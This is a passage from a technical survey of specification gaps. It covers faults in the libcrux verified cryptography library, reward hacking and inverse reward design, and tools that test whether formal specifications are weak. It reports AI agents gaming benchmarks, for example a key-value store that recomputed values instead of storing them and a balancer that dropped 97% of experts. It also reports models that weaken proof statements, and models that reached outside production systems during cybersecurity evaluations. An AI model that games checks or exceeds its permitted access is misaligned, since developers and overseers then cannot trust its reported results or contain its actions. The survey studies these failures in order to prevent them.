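| Unverified code, including wrappers | 9 | A byte-order error on some platforms | Failed decryptions in Signal |
| Wrong mathematical specification | 2 | A wrong rounding constant | None, the code was right |
| False proof that nobody ran | 1 | A claim that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | None |
| Unsound axioms | 1 | Multiplication defined as squaring | None |

Some of the faults in unverified code were serious. In hpke-rs, a 32-bit message counter could wrap round to zero and repeat a nonce under the same key, much as happened in the Wi-Fi attack. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) describes another fault, in code that implements ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. A verifier must reject a signature if any number in its main part is too large, and in the smallest version of ML-DSA the limit is 130,994. The programmer had doubled a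 constant in the verifier's check, which raised the limit to 262,066. The signature format can't represent anything above 131,072, so the check never rejected a signature. The code that creates signatures used the correct limit. Cryspen repaired the verifier in March.

The two wrong specifications concern ML-KEM, a standard by which two parties agree on a secret key. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them again. The standard expands x to 3329x/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round a division this way, a program adds half the divisor before dividing and drops the remainder:

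⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

The formal specification for decompression added 1,664 where it should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. The author had apparently copied the constant from compression, where it is correct because the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 832 and the standard gives 0. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* claims that the two disagree on every input for all five values of d in the standard. This is slightly too strong, since at d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs. The other specification error left out a conversion step in encryption, so the formula added polynomials in two different representations.

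In both cases, the Rust code followed the standard, so an attempt to prove that it met the wrong specification should have failed. The attempt didn't fail, because the build system treated the step linking code to specification as admitted, meaning it accepted the statement without checking it. The false claim about 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, went undetected for a similar reason. The build skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that included them. The project's status table nevertheless listed that module as verified for correctness.

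The unsound axioms describe a processor instruction that multiplies two numbers. The F\* definition uses the first number twice, so for 3 and 5 it gives 9. A set of unproved lemmas describes ordinary multiplication, which contradicts the definition, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Symbolic Software concludes that the solver would accept incorrect code. But it also explains that the solver uses only the lemmas, not the definition. The lemmas it gives as examples, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero, are true of the real instruction, so it isn't clear that any incorrect program would have passed verification. Ho and colleagues guard against such errors by running many of their instruction models alongside the real processor, and one test with 3 and 5 would have exposed this error.

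### Cryspen's reply

Cryspen replied on 12 February, before Symbolic Software had published the four faults in specifications and proofs. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes that verification doesn't remove all bugs and that manual review and testing remain essential. Over the past decade, Bhargavan says, bugs repeatedly appeared in unverified stubs, wrappers and interface code, "while large verified components have remained bug-free". The post describes libcrux as a young, pre-release library whose guarantees cover only the verified modules, and it lists hax, F\* and the Rust compiler among the things users have to trust. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

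Whether Kobeissi's four later examples refute this statement depends on what counts as verified code. None of them is a fault in Rust code with a completed proof, so they don't refute the statement on a narrow reading. But a customer who consulted the status table, which marked unchecked proofs as done, would have read it more broadly. The evidence for this mislabeling is strong, because Symbolic Software names the files and settings involved. Bhargavan writes that each repository carefully documents what it proves, and that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen accepts any change. Both claims are hard to reconcile with a build that skips slow proofs. Bhargavan also announced that Cryspen was revising its documentation to be more precise.

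The claim about the past decade must be qualified in a similar way. Bhargavan reports that the HACL\* team twice found errors in its high-level specifications and had to change the code as well as the proofs. So verified components were bug-free in the sense that they met their specifications, but in those two cases the specifications were wrong.

The parties also disagree about hax itself. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) constructed five insecure Rust programs that compile, pass functional tests and translate into F\* without a warning. The programs show that the translation can hide a gap, but Kobeissi wrote them for that purpose, so they don't show that libcrux contains one. Both companies have something to gain from the argument. Cryspen's business is verified software, while Symbolic Software sells audits and in May released a competitor to hpke-rs.

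Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how systematically they documented the boundary of their proofs, whether they ran the proofs automatically, and how clearly they told users what the proofs cover. These are management practices that a company can improve without better proof technology.

### Fault rates inside and outside the boundary

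HACL\* allows a rough comparison of verified and unverified code. It has about 135,000 lines of verified C and assembly code and 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs. Bhargavan reports that the team found two specification errors in nine years, and that bugs in the stubs were more common. If "more common" means at least three bugs, the stubs had over 100 times as many faults per line as the verified code. The comparison somewhat favours verification, because stubs handle differences between platforms, which cause trouble in any software, and because the figures come from Bhargavan, who helped to build the library.

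Fonseca and colleagues looked at bug reports from four widely used systems without such proofs. In a sample of 555 bugs from one year, 12 were in the protocols, where the verified systems had none. They warn against comparing the counts directly, since the unverified systems were far larger and had many more users. Still, all four had protocol bugs that year. The researchers give a plausible explanation for the difference. One mistake is enough to cause a bug in the shim layer, but a verified component can violate its intended property only if a programmer makes a mistake in the code and somebody makes another in the specification or verifier that happens to hide it.

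The nine faults outside libcrux's proof boundary and the four inside can't be turned into rates without knowing how much code is on each side and how hard people searched it. The faults do differ in their consequences, since none of the four inside is known to have made the running code wrong. An independent test supports this for ML-KEM. *Cross-checking the post-quantum KEM behind the web* (bshastry, 2026) compared libcrux with four other libraries in about 181 million calls and found no disagreement. This is reassuring about libcrux but doesn't show that the proofs helped, because three of the other libraries did equally well and the post mentions no proofs for them.

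Counts of remaining faults also leave out those that people fixed while trying to complete a proof. Ho and colleagues found one in Rust code for FrodoKEM, another method of agreeing on keys. The function compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. It collects the differences into one 16-bit number, subtracts 1, and shifts the result right. Shifting by 16 places would always give 0 for lists that differ, but the code shifted by 8. A collected difference of 257 therefore gave 1, and one of 65,535 gave 255, the answer for equal lists. This could make the program return a value that depends on a secret it should have protected. Testing can find such faults too, and the SymCrypt team independently found a bug in its SHA-3 code that the proof had also exposed.

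Most of the faults in these studies were in ordinary, unverified code, and extending the proofs to such code is becoming cheap. Ho and colleagues estimate the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), a tool produced internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours for $467, given the public contracts and a trusted library. The proofs covered the portable version of the code, but not the faster versions that use special processor instructions. Somebody also has to write the contracts and check that they are right. Ho and colleagues report that AI models still try to "cheat" by weakening the statement they have to prove or adding an unsound assumption, so they require human approval before agents edit specifications during proof work.

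## Reward specification: what the objective does not mention

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores states or actions, and a training procedure adjusts an AI system's behaviour to raise the total score. The reward function stands in for the requirement R. For example, a designer who wants a clean floor might reward a robot for the amount of dust it collects, because a computer can measure that. Engineers now use benchmarks similarly when they have a language model rewrite a program many times and keep the versions that score best.

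Omissions are more dangerous in a reward specification than in ordinary programming. A programmer may fill a gap in a specification out of habit, in which case it does no harm. An optimizer compares many candidates only by their scores, so if neglecting something unmentioned raises the score, a long enough search will probably find a candidate that neglects it. Similarly, an automated prover may prove a formal statement in a sense nobody intended.

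### How an unmentioned variable reaches its limit

Suppose a robot has eight hours to pack and deliver boxes. It spends x hours delivering, at 10 boxes an hour, and the remaining y = 8 − x hours packing. The share of boxes that arrive intact is y/8. The owner wants to maximize the number of boxes that arrive intact, 10x · y/8, but writes a reward equal to the number delivered, 10x.

| Hours delivering (x) | Hours packing (y) | Reward: boxes delivered | Boxes intact |
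|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 20 |
| 6 | 2 | 60 | 15 |
| 8 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

Up to four hours of delivering, the reward and the number of intact boxes rise together, so an owner who checked only the early improvements would be satisfied with the reward. Beyond four hours, the reward keeps rising while the number of intact boxes falls, and under the plan with the highest reward every box breaks. This happens because packing takes time that could earn reward, not because the reward favours breakage. The highest-reward plan therefore includes as little packing as the rules allow. If a rule required one hour, the plan would include exactly one hour. Only by luck may an unmentioned variable go unharmed, when it doesn't compete with the reward.

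*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a system that uses AI agents to write a key–value store to fit a given description. One description set an "8 GB memory budget". The first workable program's index used all 8 GB before the program did any work, and the program ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test starting. The person who wrote the description had assumed that any reasonable program would leave some memory free. Once the team added a field for headroom, the same agent left about 15% free.

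A human worker usually fills such a gap from context. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) consider a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't mention vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if the contract didn't mention vases and the room had none when the person signed it. But people also sometimes follow the measure instead of its purpose. An auto repair shop that paid mechanics for completed repairs gave them a reason to mislead customers about which repairs their cars needed.

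### From the racing boat to current models

In the best-known early case, from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's points. The agent scored highly by circling around targets that gave points, and it never finished the race. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) described several ways a system can do harm its designer didn't intend. Two of them often result from an incomplete reward. A negative side effect is damage done on the way to a goal, such as the broken vase. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its author's intent, as the boat did.

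*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often language models exploited loopholes in tasks they carried out with software tools. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GPT-4o at 0.9%. The two Claude models completed 86.2% and 88.5% of the tasks, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o, so a model can do well on these tasks without exploiting loopholes.

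Training seems to affect the exploit rate, which was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model tuned by reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats this comparison as only suggestive because it covers one family of models and one set of tasks. The survey also advises against pooling rates from different evaluations, because a rate depends on whether the model could inspect the tests or the scoring code, how many independent runs there were, and what the researchers counted as an exploit.

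Two other papers tested models that had received no special training for the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of simple grid worlds in which the model sees one reward while the researchers also score a hidden safety objective. Leading models systematically earned high visible reward and did poorly on the hidden objective. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) ran five models 20 times each on a series of text games that contained a hack. Three of the models used the hack, often only after several games, and a model that had used it once almost always did so again. The other two never used it in this setup.

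The grid-world paper concludes that reward hacking is a structural consequence of giving capable models a proxy to optimize. Hacking rates of zero elsewhere count against a strong version of this claim, but they may not carry over to longer searches. Liu and colleagues also gave their descriptions to Claude Code, a standard coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, with up to 50 rounds to raise the score and without Jitskit's safeguards. They report hacks on at least four of the 18 descriptions. One program cut values to a fixed length, and another postponed part of its work until after timing had ended. The model was newer than the one with the zero rate, and the tasks were different, so the cause is uncertain. Still, a zero rate on short tasks is weak evidence about an agent that repeatedly receives its score and tries to improve it.

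A program can also be wrongly accepted without being a hack. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, in which 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. Nobody has shown that the models exploited anything in those cases.

### A store that stored nothing and a balancer that dropped the load

The key–value store that regenerated its test values came from an early version of Jitskit. The team had chosen key–value stores partly because their correctness is easy to check, since a read must return the last value written under the same key. They expected this check to prevent an agent from faking improvements.

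The benchmark, however, computed each value from its key and a small seed. After about 12 rounds without progress, throughput jumped roughly sixfold because the program now kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value at every read. The answers were still right, so the tests passed. In the team's main experiments, with 250 million keys and 100-byte values, the values would need 25 GB but the seeds only 4 GB, which fits in an 8 GB memory budget. A human reviewer looked at the code because the gain was so large, and found the trick.

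Besides the missing requirement, Krentsel and colleagues count the predictable test values as a model gap, which is arguably the larger fault.

 

Their sample description already states that a read returns the last value written. If that rule covers every possible value, the program violates it, because no program can rebuild 100 random bytes from a 16-byte seed. An attempt to prove the rule for all values would have failed, while a proof limited to the benchmark's values could have succeeded. To fix this, the team put hidden randomness into the values and added tests that restart the store or put its memory under pressure.

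A single assumption about the environment can determine whether a shortcut is a hack. In another test, based on recorded traffic from Meta, the keys happened to be closely spaced whole numbers. The agent used each key directly as a position in a table, which was fast but would silently return wrong results for most other kinds of key. Liu and colleagues could prevent this by scrambling the keys. But if the people who ordered the store do have such keys, they can say so in the description, and the same code becomes a legitimate optimization.

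The load balancer comes from Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, who used language models to improve algorithms for computer systems. Some large AI models consist of many subnetworks called experts, and each piece of input goes to only a few of them. Operators put copies of the popular experts on several processors (GPUs) so that none is overloaded. Half the score was for the algorithm's speed, and the other half was for

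balance = average load per GPU / highest load on any GPU.

With GPU loads of 40, 30, 20 and 10, the balance is the average load divided by the highest, or 25/40 = 0.625. If an algorithm drops nearly all the work and gives each GPU a load of 1, the balance is a perfect 1, because the ratio doesn't depend on how much work gets done. One candidate algorithm achieved high balance by assigning zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert. Krentsel and colleagues classify this as only a requirement gap. More realistic traffic would not have helped, since the objective didn't require the system to serve all the experts.

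Cheng and colleagues saw more and subtler hacks when the language model could rewrite whole files. In one task, the model deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and its program caught the resulting error and kept running. In another, where the aim was to send data cheaply, a program skipped some of the data and cut costs by 90%. The researchers recommend that the model start by editing only marked parts of the code, so that it can't change things like the memory limit.

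### Isolation assumed in two sets of evaluations

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In both cases the evaluators had assumed, without checking, that the test environment was isolated. An OpenAI model compromised production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the benchmark's reference solutions. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models had accessed the production systems of outside organisations, although the models had been told they had no internet access.

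Krentsel and colleagues also find a gap in the requirements. OpenAI's task rewarded obtaining solutions without stating that the model had to work them out inside the test environment. Anthropic didn't instruct the models to stop and report if their surroundings contradicted what they had been told. Krentsel and colleagues call both incidents reward hacking, but the label fits the first better. In the second, the models carried on with the assigned task and treated the real systems as part of the exercise, and Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The proposed repair for both is to write down isolation as an assumption and test it before the evaluation starts.

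### The written reward as evidence

The repairs so far add a missing requirement or assumption after someone notices a problem. Some researchers have instead tried to make systems infer what their designers left out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the settings the designer had in mind.

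Let v be the written reward and w the reward that the designer really wants. Let U(v, w) be the expected value, measured by w, of what a robot does in the training environment when it follows v. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in that environment:

P(v | w) = exp(β U(v, w)) / Σ exp(β U(v′, w)).

The sum runs over every reward v′ that the designer could have written, and β expresses how good the designer is at choosing among them. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of each possible w:

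P(w | v) ∝ P(v | w) P(w).

The paper's example is a designer, Alice, who trains a robot on grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. Suppose crossing lava is worth either −10 or 0 to Alice, and the robot initially gives each value a probability of 50%. Alice could write a reward that penalises lava or one that doesn't mention it. The training environment has no lava, so both rewards produce the same behaviour there, and Alice is equally likely to write either one, whichever value is correct. She writes the one that doesn't mention lava, and the robot's estimate stays at 50%.

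Now suppose the training environment did have lava on the shortest route, that the detour around it carries a penalty of 4, and that β = 1. If Alice's true penalty for lava is 10, she would write the silent reward with probability e⁻¹⁰/(e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.0025. If it is 0, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98. Her silence now lowers the probability that lava matters from 50% to about 0.25%. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore evidence of indifference only if the designer had an occasion to notice it.

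The robot then chooses the route that does best under the worst of the rewards it still considers plausible. When it meets lava, which was absent from its training, it compares a possible loss of 10 with a detour of 4 and takes the detour. In simulated grid worlds, robots that took the written reward literally often crossed the lava, while robots using this method largely avoided it, even when they had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The other robots did worse because the candidate rewards are weighted sums of the 50 numbers and the classifier's labels are not, which made the inference harder.

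Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limits of their method. The true reward, or something close to it, must be among the candidates, which are all weighted sums of given features. The model of designer error is simple. Cautious planning also makes the robot avoid new things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected that the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Later work, including *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), extended the method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines these rewards as separate pieces of evidence. This made the work easier for designers and gave better results.

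Inverse reward design wouldn't have caught the key–value store. It assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the setting the designer had in mind, and Jitskit's agent found its shortcut in that setting. The method addresses situations the designer never considered, but it offers little protection when a strong optimizer finds a loophole during training.

### Preferences visible in the state of the world

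A robot can also learn people's preferences from what they have already done to their surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people easily forget to state preferences that their environment already satisfies. They compare this to the frame problem, the need to specify what stays the same as well as what changes. If a room that people have used for years contains an unbroken vase, they have probably been taking care not to break it.

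Their algorithm considers every past that could have led to the present state s, and asks how probable s would be if the person's preferences were θ:

p(s | θ) = Σ p(past, s | θ).

Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and half the convenient routes go through the vase. The chance that it would still be intact is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, if she didn't care about it, and close to 1 if she did. An intact vase is therefore strong evidence that she wants it intact. But if none of her usual routes passed near the vase, it would be intact either way, and the robot would learn nothing from it.

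Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. The robot avoided a vase and a toy train that its reward didn't mention. It also inferred from a basket of apples that it should pick more. It used up a battery to keep the train running, while methods that penalise every side effect left the train without power. The robot failed to avoid the vase when it was on the robot's route but far from Alice's. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered more possible pasts and avoided the vase.

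The algorithm must be given a model of how the world works, the features that matter and the length of time Alice has been acting. It infers preferences only from what people have brought about. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that preference. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems. The inferred preferences also tend to favour the present state, while the task usually requires changing it, so someone has to decide how to weigh the two.

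*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of these restrictions. Its method learns the relevant features and samples possible pasts by simulating backwards from the present. In a physics simulator, it learned to make a two-legged running robot balance on its front leg, in some cases from a single snapshot of the skill. The method still needs a simulator of the environment. Lindner and colleagues also warn that a room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it, in which case the mess reveals little about how clean the owner wants it.

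Both approaches must assume something about how well people pursue what they want. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) recounts Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 proof that nobody can learn both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality from behaviour alone, without normative assumptions. The formula for inverse reward design shows why. If rewards are weighted sums of features, β and w enter P(v | w) only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves the probability unchanged. A competent designer who hates lava therefore fits the evidence exactly as well as one who loves lava and reliably writes the worst possible reward. People immediately dismiss the second explanation because they rely on a background assumption that cannot be learned from the data.

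### Incomplete contracts and implied terms

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party owes in every possible situation, and hardly any real contract does. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that turn out to be rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for similar reasons. Drafters and designers can't foresee everything, and working out every case takes a lot of work. Contracts omit terms that depend on facts courts can't verify, much as rewards omit objectives that engineers don't know how to make a system learn. People may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. On this view, designers should expect rewards to be incomplete and plan for it.

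Economists have shown that when a job combines a measurable task with one that is hard to measure, it can be better to weaken the reward for the measurable task. For example, paying teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores can keep them from neglecting everything the tests leave out. This lesson applies only partly to AI. In the earlier example, halving the reward for each delivered box changes nothing, because the robot still scores highest with no packing at all. A teacher on a fixed salary has other reasons to teach well, but the robot's reward has no other term. A weaker reward helps only if something else, however unreliable, rewards the neglected task. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed for an unreliable reward for cooperative driving to have much effect.

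Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider the law's answer more important. Courts and custom add implied terms to a contract's written ones. A worker carrying boxes walks around a vase because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need something similar, a system that predicts which actions a community would condemn and penalizes them. They don't think a fixed list of norms would work, because norms depend on the situation. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, nobody may care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients.

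This is a research proposal without an algorithm, but *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) has since applied the comparison to language models, where nobody can list and score every possible output. Language models have also made part of the proposal easier, because they learn a great deal about human customs from text. But Krentsel and colleagues warn that AI agents may not reliably apply their broad knowledge when the written requirements leave something out. Jitskit's agent wrote a database that didn't store its data, even though a current model could almost certainly explain that a database has to do so.

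Even a system that inferred every implied term correctly would not provide a formal guarantee unless somebody also wrote those terms down.

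## How missing assumptions are found

Trying to write a machine-checked proof is a good way to find missing environment assumptions. If the conclusion needs an assumption that nobody wrote down, nobody can finish the proof, because a proof checker can't use facts from a figure or from common sense. Proving is a poor way to find missing parts of a requirement, because leaving them out means there is less to prove and makes the proof easier. Finding those omissions takes other tests.

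### Stuck proofs and countermodels

One way to find a missing assumption is to give a proof checker the premises and the conclusion and try to build the derivation. If the attempt gets stuck, the statement nobody could derive, or something that implies it, is a candidate for the missing premise. In Euclid's first proposition, the derivation gets stuck at showing that the two circles have a point in common.

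A proof can also get stuck because the program is wrong, the tool needs a hint or the conclusion is too strong. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024) give an example of the last problem in *IronSpec*, a framework for testing specifications. A programmer wants a sorting program to return the input's items in increasing order, but specifies that the output must be in increasing order and equal to the input. No program can satisfy this for the list 2, 1, so a correct sorting program will fail verification, and the programmer may spend a long time looking for a fault in the code.

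A countermodel, in which the premises hold but the conclusion fails, shows that the premises are too weak. For example, Euclid's first proposition assumes that two circles intersect, but in the plane of points with rational coordinates, his postulates hold and the circles have no point in common. Failing to find a countermodel doesn't prove that the premises are sufficient, and finding one doesn't determine which premise to add.

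The philosopher Imre Lakatos examined how mathematicians make that choice in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a dialogue about Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The class in the dialogue starts from a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Remove one face and stretch the rest of the surface flat, as if it were rubber. This lowers V − E + F by one.
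2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one from the outside. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a corner, so the total again stays the same.
4. One triangle remains, with 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the missing face gives 2.

*Proofs and Refutations*, by Imre Lakatos, is a classroom dialogue about Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it is a counterexample, because 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One pupil replies that it isn't a polyhedron at all, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. Another retreats to a safe class, such as solids without dents or holes, and so gives up many solids for which the formula is true. Lakatos prefers to find the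 step of the proof that fails for the counterexample and make it a condition of the theorem. Here, that step is removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube because its surface is in two separate pieces. The improved theorem covers only solids whose surface can be stretched this way.

This theorem also fails for a cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle of its top face. The surface stretches flat, but 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The top face is now a ring, and a line from the inner edge of the ring to the outer edge adds an edge without adding a face. Step 2 relies on the unstated assumption that every such line cuts a face in two, so this becomes a second condition. When a counterexample violates none of the written steps, Lakatos's rule is to look for an unwritten step that it does violate, called a hidden lemma, and write it down.

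The method only handles counterexamples that somebody has thought of. Monster-barring is also sometimes justified, as when Paulson dismissed protocol "attacks" that real message formats rule out.

### Searching a model for violations

A model checker, the kind of tool Lowe used on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, searches for counterexamples automatically. When it finds a violation, it returns a trace, the sequence of events that leads to it.

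Suppose a pump fills a tank that overflows at level 4. A controller reads the level once a second and switches the pump off at a reading of 2 or more. In the model, the water rises only while the pump runs, but there is no limit on how fast. A model checker returns a trace in which the level is 1 at one reading and 4 at the next. If the real pump is too slow for that, the engineer can add the assumption that the level rises by at most one between readings. The checker then finds no overflow, because the pump always stops at 2. If the real pump is fast enough, the engineer has to change the controller. The trace is the same in both cases, so choosing the right fix requires knowing how fast the real pump fills the tank.

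A model checker can find missing assumptions only about things already in the model. Neither version of the model contains rain, so no trace will show rain filling the tank. The checker also checks only the system sizes it searches, so Lowe needed a separate argument for larger networks.

### Vacuity checks

A check can also succeed because there was nothing to check. For example, the rule that someone answers every alarm within a minute is true in any model where no alarm can sound. In program verification, the usual cause is in the preconditions, the conditions that inputs must meet for the specification to apply. If the preconditions contradict one another, no input meets them all and the specification is vacuous.

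A simple test is to have the prover try to derive a contradiction from the preconditions. If it succeeds, the preconditions can't all be true. If it fails, they may be consistent, or the contradiction may be too hard for the prover to find, as Silva and colleagues point out. The test also can't detect preconditions that are too narrow, since they pass if even one input satisfies them.

Goldweber and colleagues recount how, in January 2022, the company Notional Finance discovered that its verified smart contract, already in use, allowed double spending. Part of the specification was vacuous, and people who inspected it by hand had missed this.

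### Changing the specification or the code

Mutation testing makes small deliberate changes and checks whether anything fails. IronSpec changes the specification and leaves the code and the proof as they are. It discards changes that loosen the specification or don't affect its meaning. If the old proof still passes with a stricter version, the code does something that the original specification didn't require, and the developer has to decide whether the specification should require it.

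Suppose a specification requires that a withdrawal leave the customer's balance no higher than before. A mutation changes "no higher" to "lower", and the proof still passes because the code subtracts a positive amount. The developer can see that the original wording would have accepted a program that pays out the money and leaves the balance unchanged.

Many surviving mutations are harmless, because authors often leave a specification loose on purpose. A more serious limit is that the method compares the specification with the code, so it may miss something the same person forgot in both.

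IronSpec adds two tests that work before any code exists. One automatically flags outputs that the specification doesn't tie to the inputs. In the other, the developer has to think of a concrete case and then try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. For example, trying an empty list as the output for the input 1, 6, 7, 2 would expose the weak sorting specification in *claimcheck*.

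Goldweber and colleagues used these tools to find ten specification bugs in six open-source verified systems, with at least one in each. The systems include Amazon's encryption library, a file server and a formal specification of Ethereum. People had checked these specifications by reading them, a practice developers often defend by saying that specifications are short.

### DafnyCert: proof that a specification is weak or strong

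A surviving mutation is only a hint. DafnyCert, which Silva and colleagues released in November 2026, produces evidence that anyone can recheck. It works on programs in Dafny, a language in which each method (a procedure) comes with preconditions for its inputs and postconditions for its outputs, and an automatic prover checks the code against them. The tool's definitions depend on how many outputs the specification allows for each admissible input, meaning an input that meets the preconditions:

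| Specification | Definition | Example with input x and output y, both whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Some input is admissible, and every admissible input has exactly one allowed output | y = 2x |
| Weak | Some admissible input has more than one allowed output | y ≥ x |
| Vacuous | No input is admissible | Precondition: x > 5 and x < 3 |
| Infeasible | Some admissible input has no allowed output | y > x and y < x |

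To prove that a specification is strong, DafnyCert writes a harness, a small program that calls the method twice with the same input and asks Dafny to prove that the results are equal. Dafny reasons about a call only from the method's specification and ignores its code. If P is the precondition and Q the postcondition, the proof therefore has to establish, for all x, y and y′,

P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) ∧ Q(x, y′) ⇒ y = y′.

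If the postcondition is y = 2x, both results must be 2x and the proof succeeds. If it is y ≥ x, an input of 3 could give 3 as one result and 4 as the other, so the proof fails. A successful proof in the harness shows that the specification allows at most one output for each input, and the method's own code, which Dafny has already verified, shows that there is at least one. Silva and colleagues assume that methods are deterministic and that the preconditions of a specification certified as strong can be met.

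A specification may be strong even when the harness fails. One method in the data adds neighbouring numbers in a list. Its specification fixes the length of the result and every element, but Dafny needed a few extra proof steps to verify that two lists with the same length and the same elements are equal. To show that a specification is weak, DafnyCert looks for a second program that also satisfies it, and an input on which the two programs give different results.

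In the ladder example, a method receives the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can take. It should return the fewest extra rungs needed to make the ladder climbable. The benchmark that supplied the specification had labelled it strong, but the postcondition required only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the whole method with an instruction to return 0, and Dafny verified it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

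Such crude replacements work well. In a sample of 491 methods, replacing the body with default values exposed about 73% of the weak specifications that any mutation exposed. A reviewer can apply the same test without a tool by asking what else would satisfy the text, starting with a program that does nothing. At Balancer, a pool that sold its tokens at any price would have satisfied both properties Certora proved, and that observation leads directly to the two missing properties. The review needs no formal model, but it depends on the reviewer thinking of the right alternatives.

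Silva and colleagues applied DafnyCert to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks and certified 91.3% of them automatically. They completed four of the remaining 340 by hand and gave the rest to a language model, Claude Sonnet 5. The same validator checks every certificate, so nobody has to trust the model. In total, 587 specifications were strong and 3,323 were weak. This ratio is weak evidence about verified software in general, because a language model was asked to write both a weak and a strong specification for every problem in the larger benchmark.

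The certificates contradicted 16.3% of the benchmarks' own labels, partly because the larger benchmark gives each file one label even if the file contains several methods. But even in files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong turned out to be weak. In the smaller benchmark, the certificates contradicted 20 of the 218 human labels. In 19 of those cases, people had labelled a specification strong when it allowed more than one result.

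### Definite specifications that still omit something

In the twentieth case, by contrast, people had labelled the specification weak, but DafnyCert certified it as strong. Both labels were right by their own standards. The specification was strong because it allowed exactly one behaviour, but that behaviour was wrong for the task.

A weak specification isn't necessarily wrong, either. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers called it strong, although an empty list always satisfies it. The corrected version also requires every shared element to appear in the result. It is still weak by the definition in DafnyCert, because for the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 it allows both 2, 3 and 3, 2, but nothing is missing from it if the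 user doesn't care about the order.

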